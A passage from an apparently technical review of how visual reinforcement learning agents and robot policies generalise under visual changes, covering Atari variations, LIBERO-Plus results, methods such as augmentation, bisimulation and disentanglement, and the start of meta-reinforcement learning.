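To check that the variations were easier, the team recruited people online and analysed results from 128 of them. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. People scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where extra police cars chase the player, and further in Ms. Pac-Man, though by less than the agents' scores. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms, lost more than half its score on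 10 of the 15 games.

The comparison favours people because they had 15 minutes with the variation and could learn from one episode to the next, whereas the agents had no chance to adapt. Everyone also played the variation last, after the most practice. In some games, people's scores were already low, so they could not fall far. In Boxing, for example, PPO fell from far above the human score to about the same level. Kangaroo and River Raid with restricted shooting are more convincing, because people overtook agents that had beaten them easily in the original game.

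Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that received the positions or outlines of objects instead of the full image. Recolouring barely affected a version of PPO that saw only the objects' masks, which contain no colour. It scored 96 in Boxing with either colour, and in River Raid it scored 7,958 before the recolouring and 7,850 after. But it still scored zero in the safe version of Kangaroo.

### A more favourable result

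Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) reached a more encouraging conclusion with simulated robots in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*. They first trained 240 networks to compress each camera image into a short list of numbers. They then used reinforcement learning to train more than 10,000 policies that took these numbers as input, for tasks such as reaching for a cube and pushing it with robot fingers.

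Many of the policies were surprisingly robust to realistic shifts, including the move from simulation to a real robot. Performance on a simple prediction task using the compressed images reliably indicated which policies would cope with a shift.

The robot results are hard to compare directly with the Atari results. The robot study used a few related tasks, and its encoder was trained on many images before policy training began. A cube's colour could therefore be missing from the policy's training data but present in the encoder's. An Atari agent learns to process images and to act at the same time, from one version of the game, so a colour missing from that version is new to the whole network. The robot study does show that policies trained by reinforcement learning are not always brittle.

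### Pretrained robot policies

Since 2025 most tests of this kind have used vision-language-action models. These are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl", and output a robot's movements. Developers usually train them to imitate demonstrations, with reinforcement learning as an optional last stage. The tests are therefore more relevant to robustness to latent changes than to reinforcement learning itself.

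The usual benchmark is LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Many models succeed in more than 95% of trials. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted by amounts too small to see.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such policies under seven kinds of change, none of which alters the physics. The table shows the average fall in success rate across the ten policies, in percentage points.

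| Change | What varies | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Up to twice the distance, a new position around the scene, or a turn of 2° to 10° | 62 |
| Robot's starting pose | Joint angles shift by 0.1 to 0.5 (presumably radians, so about 6° to 29°) | 60 |
| Sensor noise | Blur and other image distortions | 40 |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a new position for the target | 30 |
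| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 30 |
| Instruction | A language model rewords it | 25 |
| Background | New textures for the walls, floor or table | 23 |

The averages combine very different results. One policy, $\pi_0$, fell from 94.2% to 6.6% when the arm started in a new pose, but only to 79.6% under new lighting. RIPT-VLA, which adds a stage of reinforcement learning, did no better than the similar OpenVLA-OFT, which relies on imitation. RIPT-VLA scored 58.3% with a new viewpoint and 36.7% from a new pose, compared with 59.7% and 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT.

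A policy can withstand a change of viewpoint or lighting partly because one of its inputs hardly changes. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, receives images from an external camera and from one on the robot's wrist, and the change of viewpoint affects only the external camera. A version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8% of trials after the change of viewpoint. With the external camera blacked out completely, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials.

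#### Moving the object

Fei and colleagues distinguished layout changes that add unfamiliar objects to the scene from those that move the target. Several policies' success fell only slightly when objects were added, but success dropped sharply when the target moved.

Zhou and colleagues measured how far the target object could move before the models failed. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ failed completely once it was more than 0.2 units from its usual place (the paper doesn't define the unit). The newer $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units. Often the arm reached for where the object had been in training. It made the same grasping motion when the team removed the object, and when they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of soup, it picked up the soup.

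In these cases, the agent fails to meet the same-rule demand, like an agent in the key-and-exit room that walks to the cell where the key used to be.

#### Ignoring the instruction

Rewording the instruction lowered success comparatively little, but this may be because the policies often ignored it. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and much worse only on the group with the longest tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped nearly to zero, and the arm tended to carry on with the original task. Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with random letters and got nearly the same movement.

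A policy that ignores its instruction will pass any test that only rewords the instruction. Similarly, an agent that always goes right will perform just as well after a wall is repainted.

#### Two changes at once

Real environments rarely change in one respect at a time. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, drawn from six kinds, with 2,000 trials for each. Let $s_0$ be the success rate with no change, $s_A$ and $s_B$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{AB}$ the rate with both. If each change removed the same fraction of successes whether or not the other was present, then

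$$s_{AB} = \frac{s_A\, s_B}{s_0}$$

For example, if the rates were 97% with no change, 60% with one change and 40% with the other, the formula would predict about 25% with both. The paper's measure is a covariance, which is negative exactly when $s_{AB}$ is below the formula's prediction. The covariance was consistently negative, so testing changes separately overestimates how well agents cope when the changes occur together.

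### Where the scores stand in late 2026

Fei and colleagues turned their changes into a benchmark of 10,030 tasks, also called LIBERO-Plus. The best of the ten policies they tested, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 69.6% of them. Later policies have done better. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists $\pi_{0.5}$ at 85.7% and reports an overall score of 87.8% for its own policy, but that policy's scores for the seven categories, weighted by the number of tasks in each, average only about 83%. Several other recent policies reach about 80% without training on the altered tasks, including *CIALLO* (2026) at 80.8%.

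Policies with nearly the same total score can have different weaknesses, as the first three in the next table do. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | X-VLA | Leap-VLA | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4 | 23.4 | 77.2 | 75.4 |
| Starting pose | 31.9 | 89.7 | 68.4 | 77.5 |
| Sensor noise | 75.8 | 62.7 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Object layout | 74.2 | 71.8 | – | 85.7 |
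| Lighting | 88.7 | 88.2 | 53.5 | 96.9 |
| Instruction | 79.5 | 75.7 | – | 85.6 |
| Background | 93.3 | 96.0 | 55.6 | 94.6 |
| **All tasks** | 69.6 | 71.4 | 69.2 | 85.7 |

Trained agents still usually do worst when the viewpoint or starting pose changes. The baseline in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) scored 48.2% with new viewpoints and 51.4% with new starting poses, compared with 96.0% under new lighting. The policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 65.7%, 60.8% and 94.9% on the same three changes. Starting pose was also the weakest category in *JevVLA* (2026).

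The exception is *Leap-VLA* (2026), whose policy copes fairly well with a new viewpoint or pose but poorly with new lighting or backgrounds. Its developers attribute the poor results to overfitting to the colours and brightness of the training images. So no variable is hard for every policy. Gains in one category can also come with losses in another. The policy in *X-World* (2026) scored 72.5% from new poses, compared with 31.9% for its comparison policy, but did 16.1 points worse than that policy with noisy images.

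In these figures, a difference of a few points between two policies means little unless the same team ran both under the same conditions. *ΔWAM* lists two results for $\pi_0$ on the same benchmark, 53.6% and, in a rerun, 69.4%. Its score for new viewpoints rose from 13.8% to 61.0% in the rerun.

Success on LIBERO-Plus doesn't carry over reliably to other robots either. RoboTwin 2.0-Plus makes the same seven kinds of change to tasks for two-armed robots. On these tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 78.4% with no change, 49.6% under new lighting and 27.6% from new starting poses. On a real robot that moved ingredients, its average progress fell from 0.73 in normal conditions to 0.53 under red light and 0.10 under green light. These averages are rough because each condition had only three trials, but they are far below the 96.9% under simulated lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus.

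### What separates the changes that agents survive

The number of latent variables that change explains little about how much an agent's performance drops. Filling in one segment was enough to make the Amidar agent fail. In Space Invaders, moving the shields three pixels, which people often don't notice, cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475, while PPO lost less than a fifth of its score. Bigger changes to a single variable usually do more harm. For example, a robot usually does worse the farther its target is moved.

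The outcome depends more on whether the change removes something the policy was using. PPO could play Breakout with red bricks but not with a red paddle and ball, presumably because it needs to locate the paddle and ball constantly but can do without the bricks' colours. Pong agents needed the opponent's movement, which a person would treat as optional. Robot policies with a wrist camera kept a useful view when the outside camera moved. A designer can't always predict these dependencies from the task, because they come from what the agent happened to learn.

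A second factor is whether the old movements still work. A policy that replays a memorised motion can succeed when there are extra objects on the table, because the correct movement is the same, but the motion is wrong if the target has moved. This helps to explain why robot policies tolerated distractors and new backgrounds better than moved targets and new starting poses. It doesn't explain the effect of a new camera viewpoint, which leaves the correct movement unchanged. A new viewpoint changes almost every pixel, so the policy may no longer be able to tell where anything is.

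Varied training also helps, but more with some variables than others. After Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations from altered scenes, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new viewpoints, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses.

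## How can an agent be trained to respond only to the variables that matter?

An agent that sees only images never receives the latent variables, so its designer can't give it a list of variables to ignore. Training has to teach it to ignore the wall's colour, for example, while still responding to the key's position. The four main methods are to alter the training images, compare several training environments, group states by what follows from them, or give each latent variable a separate place in the agent's internal representation. Some researchers also train several policies to agree with one another. All these methods assume fixed dynamics.

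Most methods focus on the encoder, the part of a neural network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, called a code. The policy then uses the code to choose actions.

### Altering the training images

Data augmentation starts with images that the agent has collected and a list of alterations that the designer considers harmless. Many agents learn a function $Q(o,a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ after observation $o$ and acting well from then on. In a simple version of augmentation, each training step reduces

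$$\Big(Q(\tau(o), a) - \big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q(o', a')\,\big]\Big)^2$$

where $\tau$ is the alteration, $r$ the reward, $o'$ the next observation and $\bar Q$ an older copy of $Q$. The part in square brackets is the target. It stays the same when $\tau$ repaints the wall, so the agent learns to give each action the same value in a red room and a blue one.

According to *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026), DrQ alters the images used to compute both the predicted value and its target, while SVEA leaves the target's image unaltered. This keeps SVEA's errors on heavily altered images out of the target.

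Common alterations include shifting the image by a few pixels, passing it through a random filter that changes its colours, and blending it with an unrelated photograph. Each can do harm in some tasks. A colour filter would make an agent fail the Breakout test where a brick's colour decides whether it earns or loses a point. In the key-and-exit room, a photograph might hide the key, which occupies one of 64 cells. In *Representation Convergence*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) object that human experts must design the alterations for each kind of task.

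Well-chosen alterations can help a lot. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on clean images and tested them zero-shot under seven kinds of visual change. The table gives average returns on six simulated control tasks (maximum 1,000) and four robot-arm tasks.

| Method | Approach | Control tasks | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Standard training | 599 | 40 |
| DrQ-v2 | Small shifts of the image | 626 | 41 |
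| SVEA | Strong alterations, unaltered target | 726 | 83 |
| SRM | Random removal of parts of the image's frequency spectrum | 752 | 92 |
| VIGOR | Strong alterations to half of each batch | 778 | 132 |

VIGOR adds augmentation to TD-MPC2, an agent that plans ahead with a learned model $d$. The model predicts the next code from the current code and action, then uses its own prediction to look another step ahead. If a strange background distorts the first code, the error can grow with every step. To prevent this, VIGOR reduces

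$$\big\| d(z_t, a_t) - z^{w}_{t+1} \big\|^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the code of the current image, which is strongly altered half the time, and $z^{w}_{t+1}$ is the code of the next image, which is only slightly shifted. The model must therefore predict the same future from a distorted image as from a normal one. Another loss term keeps the codes of the two versions of an image close together.

When Park and colleagues altered every image strongly instead, the agent earned only 48% of VIGOR's return on the control tasks, so more augmentation isn't always better. They also found that VIGOR still generalised well with other families of alterations. The robot-arm average needs some caution because a minority of high scores accounts for much of it. It falls from 132 to 59 when the top and bottom quarters of the scores are left out.

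A test may also resemble the augmentation used in training. Batra and Sukhatme (2024), in *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, point out that researchers train agents with random colour filters and then test them on random colours. A good score in such a test shows that the agent copes with the alterations the designer chose, but gives little evidence about how it would handle changes the designer did not foresee.

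Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding How to Reduce Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, derived a bound that helps to explain why augmentation works. Let $\varrho$ be the largest distance between the code of a clean image and the code of the same image with a distraction added. The distraction then contributes at most

$$L_r L_\pi\, \varrho\; \frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

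to the generalisation gap, where $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how sharply the reward and the policy can vary, and $T+1$ is the number of steps. Over 100 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction is about 63, so even a small distortion of the code can matter. On two control tasks with video backgrounds, SVEA and PIE-G changed their codes less than DrQ did, which fits their better test scores.

The bound limits the gap but does not guarantee a high return. An encoder that gave every image the same code would make $\varrho$ zero, but the agent could not find the key. Codes that are close but not identical can also lead to different actions, so *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the policy itself to act consistently on original and altered images.

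### Comparing training environments

Invariant causal prediction identifies the variables that matter using data from several environments instead of a designer's list. It takes a set of variables and a record of transitions, each labelled with the environment it came from. It then looks for variables that predict a chosen target, such as the reward, in the same way in every environment.

Suppose the wall is red in one training environment whenever the key starts on the left, and in another whenever the key starts on the right. A rule for predicting the key's position from the wall's colour that works in the first environment fails in the second. A rule based on the position itself works in both, so the method keeps the position and discards the colour.

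Zhang and colleagues apply this test repeatedly, because the variables that affect the reward now are not the only ones that affect the return. In the room it would work as follows:

1. The reward depends on the agent's position, the exit's position and whether the agent is carrying the key. That makes five numbers.
2. Whether the agent is carrying the key depends in turn on the key's position, which adds two more.
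3. Nothing in the set depends on the wall's colour, so the procedure stops with seven of the eight latent variables.

Their main theorem states that the reward's direct and indirect causes are sufficient in every environment of the family, including ones the agent has never visited. If two observations agree on these variables, every action gives the same expected reward and the same probabilities for their next values, so an agent can ignore everything else without losing return.

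The theorem needs three assumptions. The family must consist of block MDPs, so that each observation comes from only one latent state. Variables at one time step may affect only the reward at that step and the variables at the next. Each environment must differ through an intervention on a single variable, such as the colour of a wall. Finding the right variables from data also requires training environments whose interventions expose every misleading correlation. Two environments that both pair red walls with keys on the left would not show that this correlation is misleading.

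Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a system with three variables, one of them irrelevant. After training in three environments, the method discarded the irrelevant variable and made predictions in new environments without error. An ordinary linear predictor gave that variable some weight, so its error grew without limit as the variable took more extreme values.

The cost of this version grows exponentially with the number of variables. Eight variables have 256 subsets, but the 12,288 numbers in the room's image have so many that the count runs to 3,700 digits. For images, Zhang and colleagues instead train an encoder with two parts, one for what the environments share and one for what is specific to each. The objective is

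$$J = J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C H$$

where $J_D$ is the error in predicting the next image, $J_R$ the error in predicting the reward, and $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_C$ are weights. A separate classifier tries to guess from the shared part which environment an image came from, and $H$ measures how uncertain it remains. Reducing $J$ pushes information about the environment out of the shared part.

This version has no comparable guarantee, and its results were mixed. After training with two background colours, it predicted a simulated running robot's movements against new backgrounds better than the alternatives. When Zhang and colleagues changed the camera angle in an imitation task, a competing method, invariant risk minimisation, did better after a lot of tuning.

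They also tested their method on a reinforcement learning task in which a cart must swing up a pole and balance it. The agent received the true state with some noise, plus a noise-free copy multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. The copy was easier to use than the noisy state, but it was misleading in the test, where the factor was 3. Their method had a much smaller generalisation gap than standard training on the combined data.

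### Grouping states by their consequences

Bisimulation, which groups states with the same rewards and matching successors, is a yes-or-no test. A bisimulation metric turns it into a distance:

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big[\, |R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid t,a)\big) \Big]$$

$P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ is the distribution of next states, and $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If each action leads to only one possible next state, $W_d$ is the distance between the two next states. The definition of $d$ is recursive, so it can be computed by starting with $d = 0$ for every pair of states and applying the formula repeatedly. The distances converge to a single solution because $\gamma$ is below 1.

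Take two renderings of one room state, with a red wall and a blue wall. Every action earns the same reward in both, so the reward difference is 0. The next states again differ only in colour, and their distance, which started at 0, stays there:

$$d = 0 + \gamma \times 0 = 0$$

Now suppose that one step of the episode remains and the agent stands beside the exit, with the key in one state and without it in the other. Moving onto the exit earns 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and both episodes then end. The immediate rewards differ by 1 and the successors coincide, so

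$$d = 1 + \gamma \times 0 = 1$$

One step earlier and one cell further from the exit, no action earns an immediate reward in either state. Moving towards the exit leads to the pair just described, so the distance is $0 + 0.99 \times 1 = 0.99$. The metric thus registers that the key matters before any reward arrives. (For this example the number of steps left has to count as part of the state.)

In practice an agent can't calculate the metric exactly, because it has neither the latent states nor the true probabilities. Chen and Pan (2022), in *Learning Generalizable Representations for Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Meta-Learner of Behavioral Similarities*, describe the approach of an earlier method, Deep Bisimulation for Control. It takes pairs of remembered transitions and trains the encoder $\phi$ to reduce

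$$\Big(\|\phi(s)-\phi(t)\|_1 - |r_s - r_t| - \gamma\, W_2(\hat P_s, \hat P_t)\Big)^2$$

where $\hat P_s$ and $\hat P_t$ are a learned model's predictions of the next codes, and $W_2$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute for bell-shaped distributions. The method needs no list of harmless alterations and no environment labels. It does need accurate predictions, and rewards that distinguish states which call for different actions.

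This version follows the agent's current policy instead of taking the maximum over all actions, which causes further problems. Early in training, an agent in the room may never have reached the exit with the key. Every reward it has seen is 0, so the distance between any two states is also 0, and the loss pushes the encoder to merge states with and without the key. The metric can also separate two renderings of the same state if the policy goes left in red rooms and right in blue ones. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* that the exact bisimulation metric always gives such renderings a distance of 0, but prove the same for the policy-based version only when the policy already ignores the distraction.

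Luo and colleagues also tested how much the metric helps in practice by comparing five metric-based methods with simpler ones on 370 combinations of simulated control tasks and distractions. Two of the simpler methods performed surprisingly well. DeepMDP trains its encoder to predict the reward and the next code, without comparing pairs of states, and SAC is a standard algorithm with no special protection against distractions.

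Luo and colleagues found that training the encoder on the metric loss alone did little to filter out distractions. SimSR, the best metric-based method on tasks without images, owed much of its success to predicting the next code and rescaling the codes to a fixed length, both of which can be done without a metric. Distracting greyscale videos, a common test in this field, also added little difficulty, so some earlier successes may have been easier to achieve than they looked.

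### One component for each variable

A disentangled representation keeps the irrelevant variables but stores each variable separately. Ideally, one number gives the key's row, another its column and another the wall's colour. A new wall colour then changes only one number, which the policy can learn to ignore.

Batra and Sukhatme's method, ALDA, learns such a code from the agent's ordinary training images, without augmentation. It works in four steps:

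1. An encoder turns each image into 12 numbers.
2. Each number has its own list of stored values, and ALDA replaces the number with the nearest stored value.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the image from the 12 stored values, and training reduces its error.
4. The policy receives these values for several successive images, so that it can detect movement.

More exactly, ALDA takes a weighted average of the stored values. If the encoder's $j$-th number is $f_j$ and its stored values are $v_{j1}, v_{j2}, \dots$, the result is

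$$z_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\, v_{jk}, \qquad w_{jk} \propto e^{-\beta |f_j - v_{jk}|}$$

In an invented example, the colour component has stored values of 0.2 for red and 0.5 for blue, and a green wall gives 0.9. With $\beta = 10$, blue gets 95% of the weight and $z_j$ is 0.49. With a much larger $\beta$, $z_j$ is almost exactly 0.5, and the agent acts as if the green wall were blue. The numbers for the key's position do not change.

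This works because the colour doesn't matter. If the key appeared in a row it never occupied in training, the same step could change its row in the code to the nearest familiar one and send the agent to the wrong cell. ALDA's replacement step therefore suits the same-action demand better than the same-rule demand.

ALDA also depends on training to find the right components, which images alone cannot guarantee. If $x$ and $y$ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the same is true of $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt2$, and both pairs describe the data equally well. Batra and Sukhatme acknowledge this problem and rely on the network's design to favour useful components. They chose 12 components because that was roughly the size of the true state in their tasks, but a designer may not know that size for other tasks.

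ALDA was tested on four control tasks with extreme new colours, and with a shaking camera and a video in the background. It outperformed every method it was compared with except SVEA, which it matched in some cases. SVEA had the advantage of blending a large collection of photographs into its training images, and ALDA could beat it when SVEA used other alterations instead. All the methods did much worse with the shaking camera and video. *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) applies the same idea to robots that learn by imitation and reports similar gains.

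### Training policies to agree

Policy distillation trains a new network, the student, to copy the actions of an existing policy, the teacher. Networks that start from different random weights tend to respond to irrelevant details in different ways, so averaging several students can cancel some of these responses. The method doesn't directly identify which variables are irrelevant.

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound for tasks with a symmetry. In their example, a robot arm must reach a target, and its shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around that target. The best movement relative to the arm is the same wherever the shoulder is. For an average of $N$ students, the return falls short of the optimum by at most

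$$K\left(\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

with a probability that one can choose in advance. $K$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the task, the networks and the data, and $\kappa$ measures how far the test positions can be from the training positions. For rotations of the plane, $\kappa = 2\sin(\alpha/2)$, where $\alpha$ is the largest angle between any test position and the nearest training position.

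The proof assumes a teacher that is optimal in training, infinitely wide networks, and small changes in state having only limited effects. The experiment used ordinary networks. A single student earned about 1.17 in training whatever the number of training positions, but its test return varied widely:

| Training positions | Largest angle $\alpha$ | $\kappa$ | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 1.41 | 0.39 |
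| 4 | 45° | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.39 | 1.11 |

With four training positions, averaging 10 students raised the test return from 0.78 to 0.86, and averaging 100 raised it to 0.98. One student with eight training positions still did better than 100 students with four. These results fit the bound, in which a larger $N$ shrinks only the second term.

Distillation also helped in Four Rooms, a Minigrid task which lacks such a symmetry. The teacher scored 0.92 in its training rooms and 0.74 in new ones. With one set of distillation data, a single student scored 0.72 in new rooms, and ten students averaged together scored 0.84. Students did better when their data included states beyond those on the teacher's usual routes. Collecting the most useful data took about 12% as many steps as training the teacher.

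Xie and colleagues had two agents learn from each other during training instead. Each agent collects its own experience and reduces

$$L_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual loss and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. An earlier version of the paper called the underlying idea the meta-representation hypothesis. It holds that agents which must agree will come to rely on what the images have in common beneath their appearance, because one agent's accidental habits will not suit the other's experience.

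The agents were trained on 500 levels of each Procgen game and tested on the full range. Mutual training improved the test scores in all 16 games. A single agent given twice the network size, batch size or experience still scored lower than mutually trained agents in the games where this was tested. In BigFish, the score on new levels was 0.26 with no pressure to agree ($\alpha = 0$), 16.11 with $\alpha = 1$ and 7.69 with $\alpha = 10$.

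Xie and colleagues tested whether the encoder had improved by freezing it and briefly training a new policy on top. In BigFish the new policy scored 22.67 with an encoder from mutual training and 0.19 with one from standard training. In FruitBot the scores were 11.22 and −0.39. The differences are large, but the frozen encoders were tested on only four games.

### Variables that never vary

None of these methods can learn from the data alone that a variable is irrelevant if it never varied in training. Suppose every training room has a red wall. In one family of rooms, A, colour never matters, while in another, B, the exit gives the reward without the key if the wall is green. Every possible training record has the same probability in both families, so any training method will produce the same agents, equally often, in both. An agent that fetches the key first in a green room is right in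 family A but wastes steps in family B.

Both families satisfy the principle of unchanged optimality, since a policy that depends on the wall's colour can be optimal in every room. But the agent has no information about which family it is in. It may still do well in green rooms, because its designer chose a suitable network or because it happened to ignore colour, but its training data give no reason to expect that.

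Each method needs a source of information about which variables don't matter. With data augmentation, the designer supplies it by changing the wall's colour and keeping the target the same. Invariant causal prediction needs a second environment with another colour, and Zhang and colleagues found that their method predicted the running robot less accurately when it trained with only one background. The exact bisimulation distance between a red room and a green one may be 0, but an encoder that has never received a green image hasn't been trained to give both rooms the same code.

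Disentanglement has the same limit. When Batra and Sukhatme trained ALDA in an environment with changing colours, it learned separate components for scene colour. If the colour is constant during training, the decoder can rebuild every image without a colour component, so the code has no obvious place for a new colour. The new colour will probably disturb other components, and replacing each number with a stored value will correct only small disturbances.

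Mutual training can also leave agents relying on irrelevant variables. Xie and colleagues give the example of an agent whose coins are always on the right against a red background. A second agent that has found coins on both sides can correct the first one's habit of going right. But if both agents train on the same levels, and the coin is on the right in every red one, both can learn the same habit.

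Their theory also contains a penalty for missing variation. If $Z$ is the share of all renderings that occur in training, weighted by how common they are, their lower bound on the return over the whole family includes the deduction

$$\frac{2\, r_{\max}\,(1-Z)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. If the room has ten equally common wall colours and training includes eight, then $Z = 0.8$ and the deduction is $2 \times 1 \times 0.2 / 0.01 = 40$. No agent in the room can earn more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing there. The deduction is partly an effect of a loose proof, since a policy that truly ignored colour would earn the same return with all ten. But nobody can confirm from eight colours that a policy ignores the other two.

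The amount of data needed to train with added variation grows quickly with the number of variables. Batra and Sukhatme argue that augmentation in effect averages over the irrelevant variables, which requires data for every combination of their values. Ten wall colours, ten floor colours and ten levels of brightness make 1,000 combinations. They present disentanglement as a way to avoid needing data for every combination, because an agent that stores the three variables separately could in principle learn about each one separately.

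### When an agent ignores too much

An agent can also become insensitive to variables it needs. Strong augmentation, a policy-based metric before the first reward, and too much pressure to agree can each have this effect, though Xie and colleagues' lower score at $\alpha = 10$ may have other causes. Tests that change only irrelevant variables are unlikely to reveal the problem, as with the agent that always goes right.

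Chen and Pan object more specifically that bisimulation methods can discard information the agent needs to estimate returns when they force a simple distance between codes to match the metric. That information may have little to do with how similar two states are. Their method trains a small network to estimate similarity, which leaves the codes freer to hold other information. In their experiments, this network matched the metric with less error than fixed distances did.

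The variables an agent needs also depend on its later tasks. Batra and Sukhatme describe a robot that stacks a blue cube and must next stack a red one. An encoder that has learned to ignore colour can't tell the two cubes apart, so the designer would have to retrain both the encoder and the policy. If the encoder's output still has a separate component for colour, retraining the policy may be enough.

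## What does meta-reinforcement learning ask for instead, and does adapting pay?

An agent that has learned to ignore the colour of the walls will still fail if someone swaps its controls. Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents to detect such changes and adapt to them. But finding out what has changed uses up time steps, and an agent that can do it is harder to train than one with a fixed policy.

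### Reversed buttons in a corridor

An agent stands in a long corridor with a goal 3 cells to its right. It has two buttons, "left" and "right", which work normally in half of all episodes and are reversed in the other half. The agent can see its position but not whether the buttons are reversed. An episode ends at the goal or after 20 steps, and the score is the number of steps, so lower is better.

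| Policy | Normal buttons | Reversed buttons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tells it which buttons it has | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Presses "right" once and remembers the result | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Deterministic, no memory | 3 | 20 | 11.5 |
| Presses either button at random | about 14 | about 14 | about 14 |

The policy that remembers wastes no step on the test press if the buttons are normal, because the press is also the first step towards the goal. If the buttons are reversed, the press moves the agent one cell the wrong way, and the agent then needs four presses of the other button to reach the goal.

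A deterministic policy without memory always presses the same button in the starting cell. In one of the two worlds, that button moves the agent left every time it returns to that cell, so it never reaches the goal. A policy that presses buttons at random reaches the goal within 20 steps about half the time in either world.

On average, not knowing which buttons it has costs the deterministic policy 8.5 steps, and finding out costs 1. The gain from adapting is the difference:

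$$\underbrace{11.5-4}_{\text{gain from adapting}} \;=\; \underbrace{(11.5-3)}_{\text{cost of not knowing}} \;-\; \underbrace{(4-3)}_{\text{price of identifying the task}}$$

A trained agent may also fall short of the best adaptive policy, and this training shortfall reduces the gain further.

Adapting doesn't help if knowing the task wouldn't increase the agent's return, as when the corridors differ only in how often a button fails. The same policy is optimal in all of these corridors (unchanged optimality), so a fixed policy is enough.

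### The meta-learning objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy. Meta-reinforcement learning looks for a good learning rule $f_w$, which takes the agent's experience in the current task and returns a policy. Here $w$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. Beck and colleagues define the objective over trials of $H$ episodes each, of which the first $K$ don't count:

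$$J(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Bigg[\,\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\sum_{i=K+1}^{H} G_i \;\Bigg|\; f_w, \theta\Bigg]\Bigg]$$

$G_i$ is the return in episode $i$. The outer average is over tasks $\theta$ drawn from the family, and the inner average is over chance events within a trial. Training therefore has an inner loop, in which the agent uses $f_w$ to adapt to one task, and an outer loop, in which a standard learning algorithm changes $w$ so that adaptation works better on average.

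The adaptation budget affects how many scored steps an agent uses to identify the task. In the corridor, an agent with one free episode ($K=1$) can test a button there and then needs 3 steps in every scored episode. If the trial has ten episodes and none are free, it needs an average of 4 steps in the first and 3 in each of the others, or 3.1 overall. Beck and colleagues note that a free period also encourages riskier exploration, since mistakes made during it don't lower the score.

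### Ways to adapt

#### Taking gradient steps

*Model-agnostic meta-learning*, or MAML, keeps an ordinary learning rule, the policy gradient, and learns the weights from which it starts. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method. For reinforcement learning, training repeats four steps:

1. Draw several tasks and run the policy with starting weights $w$ for a few episodes in each.
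2. In each task $\theta$, use those episodes to take a gradient step: $w_\theta = w + \alpha \nabla_w R_\theta(\pi_w)$.
3. Run each adapted policy in its own task.
4. Change the starting weights to raise the adapted policies' returns: $w \leftarrow w + \beta \nabla_w \sum_\theta R_\theta(\pi_{w_\theta})$.

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. Because $w_\theta$ came from a gradient step, the last update needs second derivatives, which makes training computationally intensive.

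A version of the corridor with a single press shows what MAML looks for. The agent earns 1 if it moves right and 0 if it moves left, and it presses "right" with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. Its expected return is $p$ with normal buttons and $1-p$ with reversed ones, so every starting value of $w$ averages 0.5 before adaptation. After one exact gradient step with $\alpha = 12$, the results differ:

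| Starting weight | $p$ at the start | Return after adapting, normal | Return after adapting, reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w=0$ | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| $w=3$ | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

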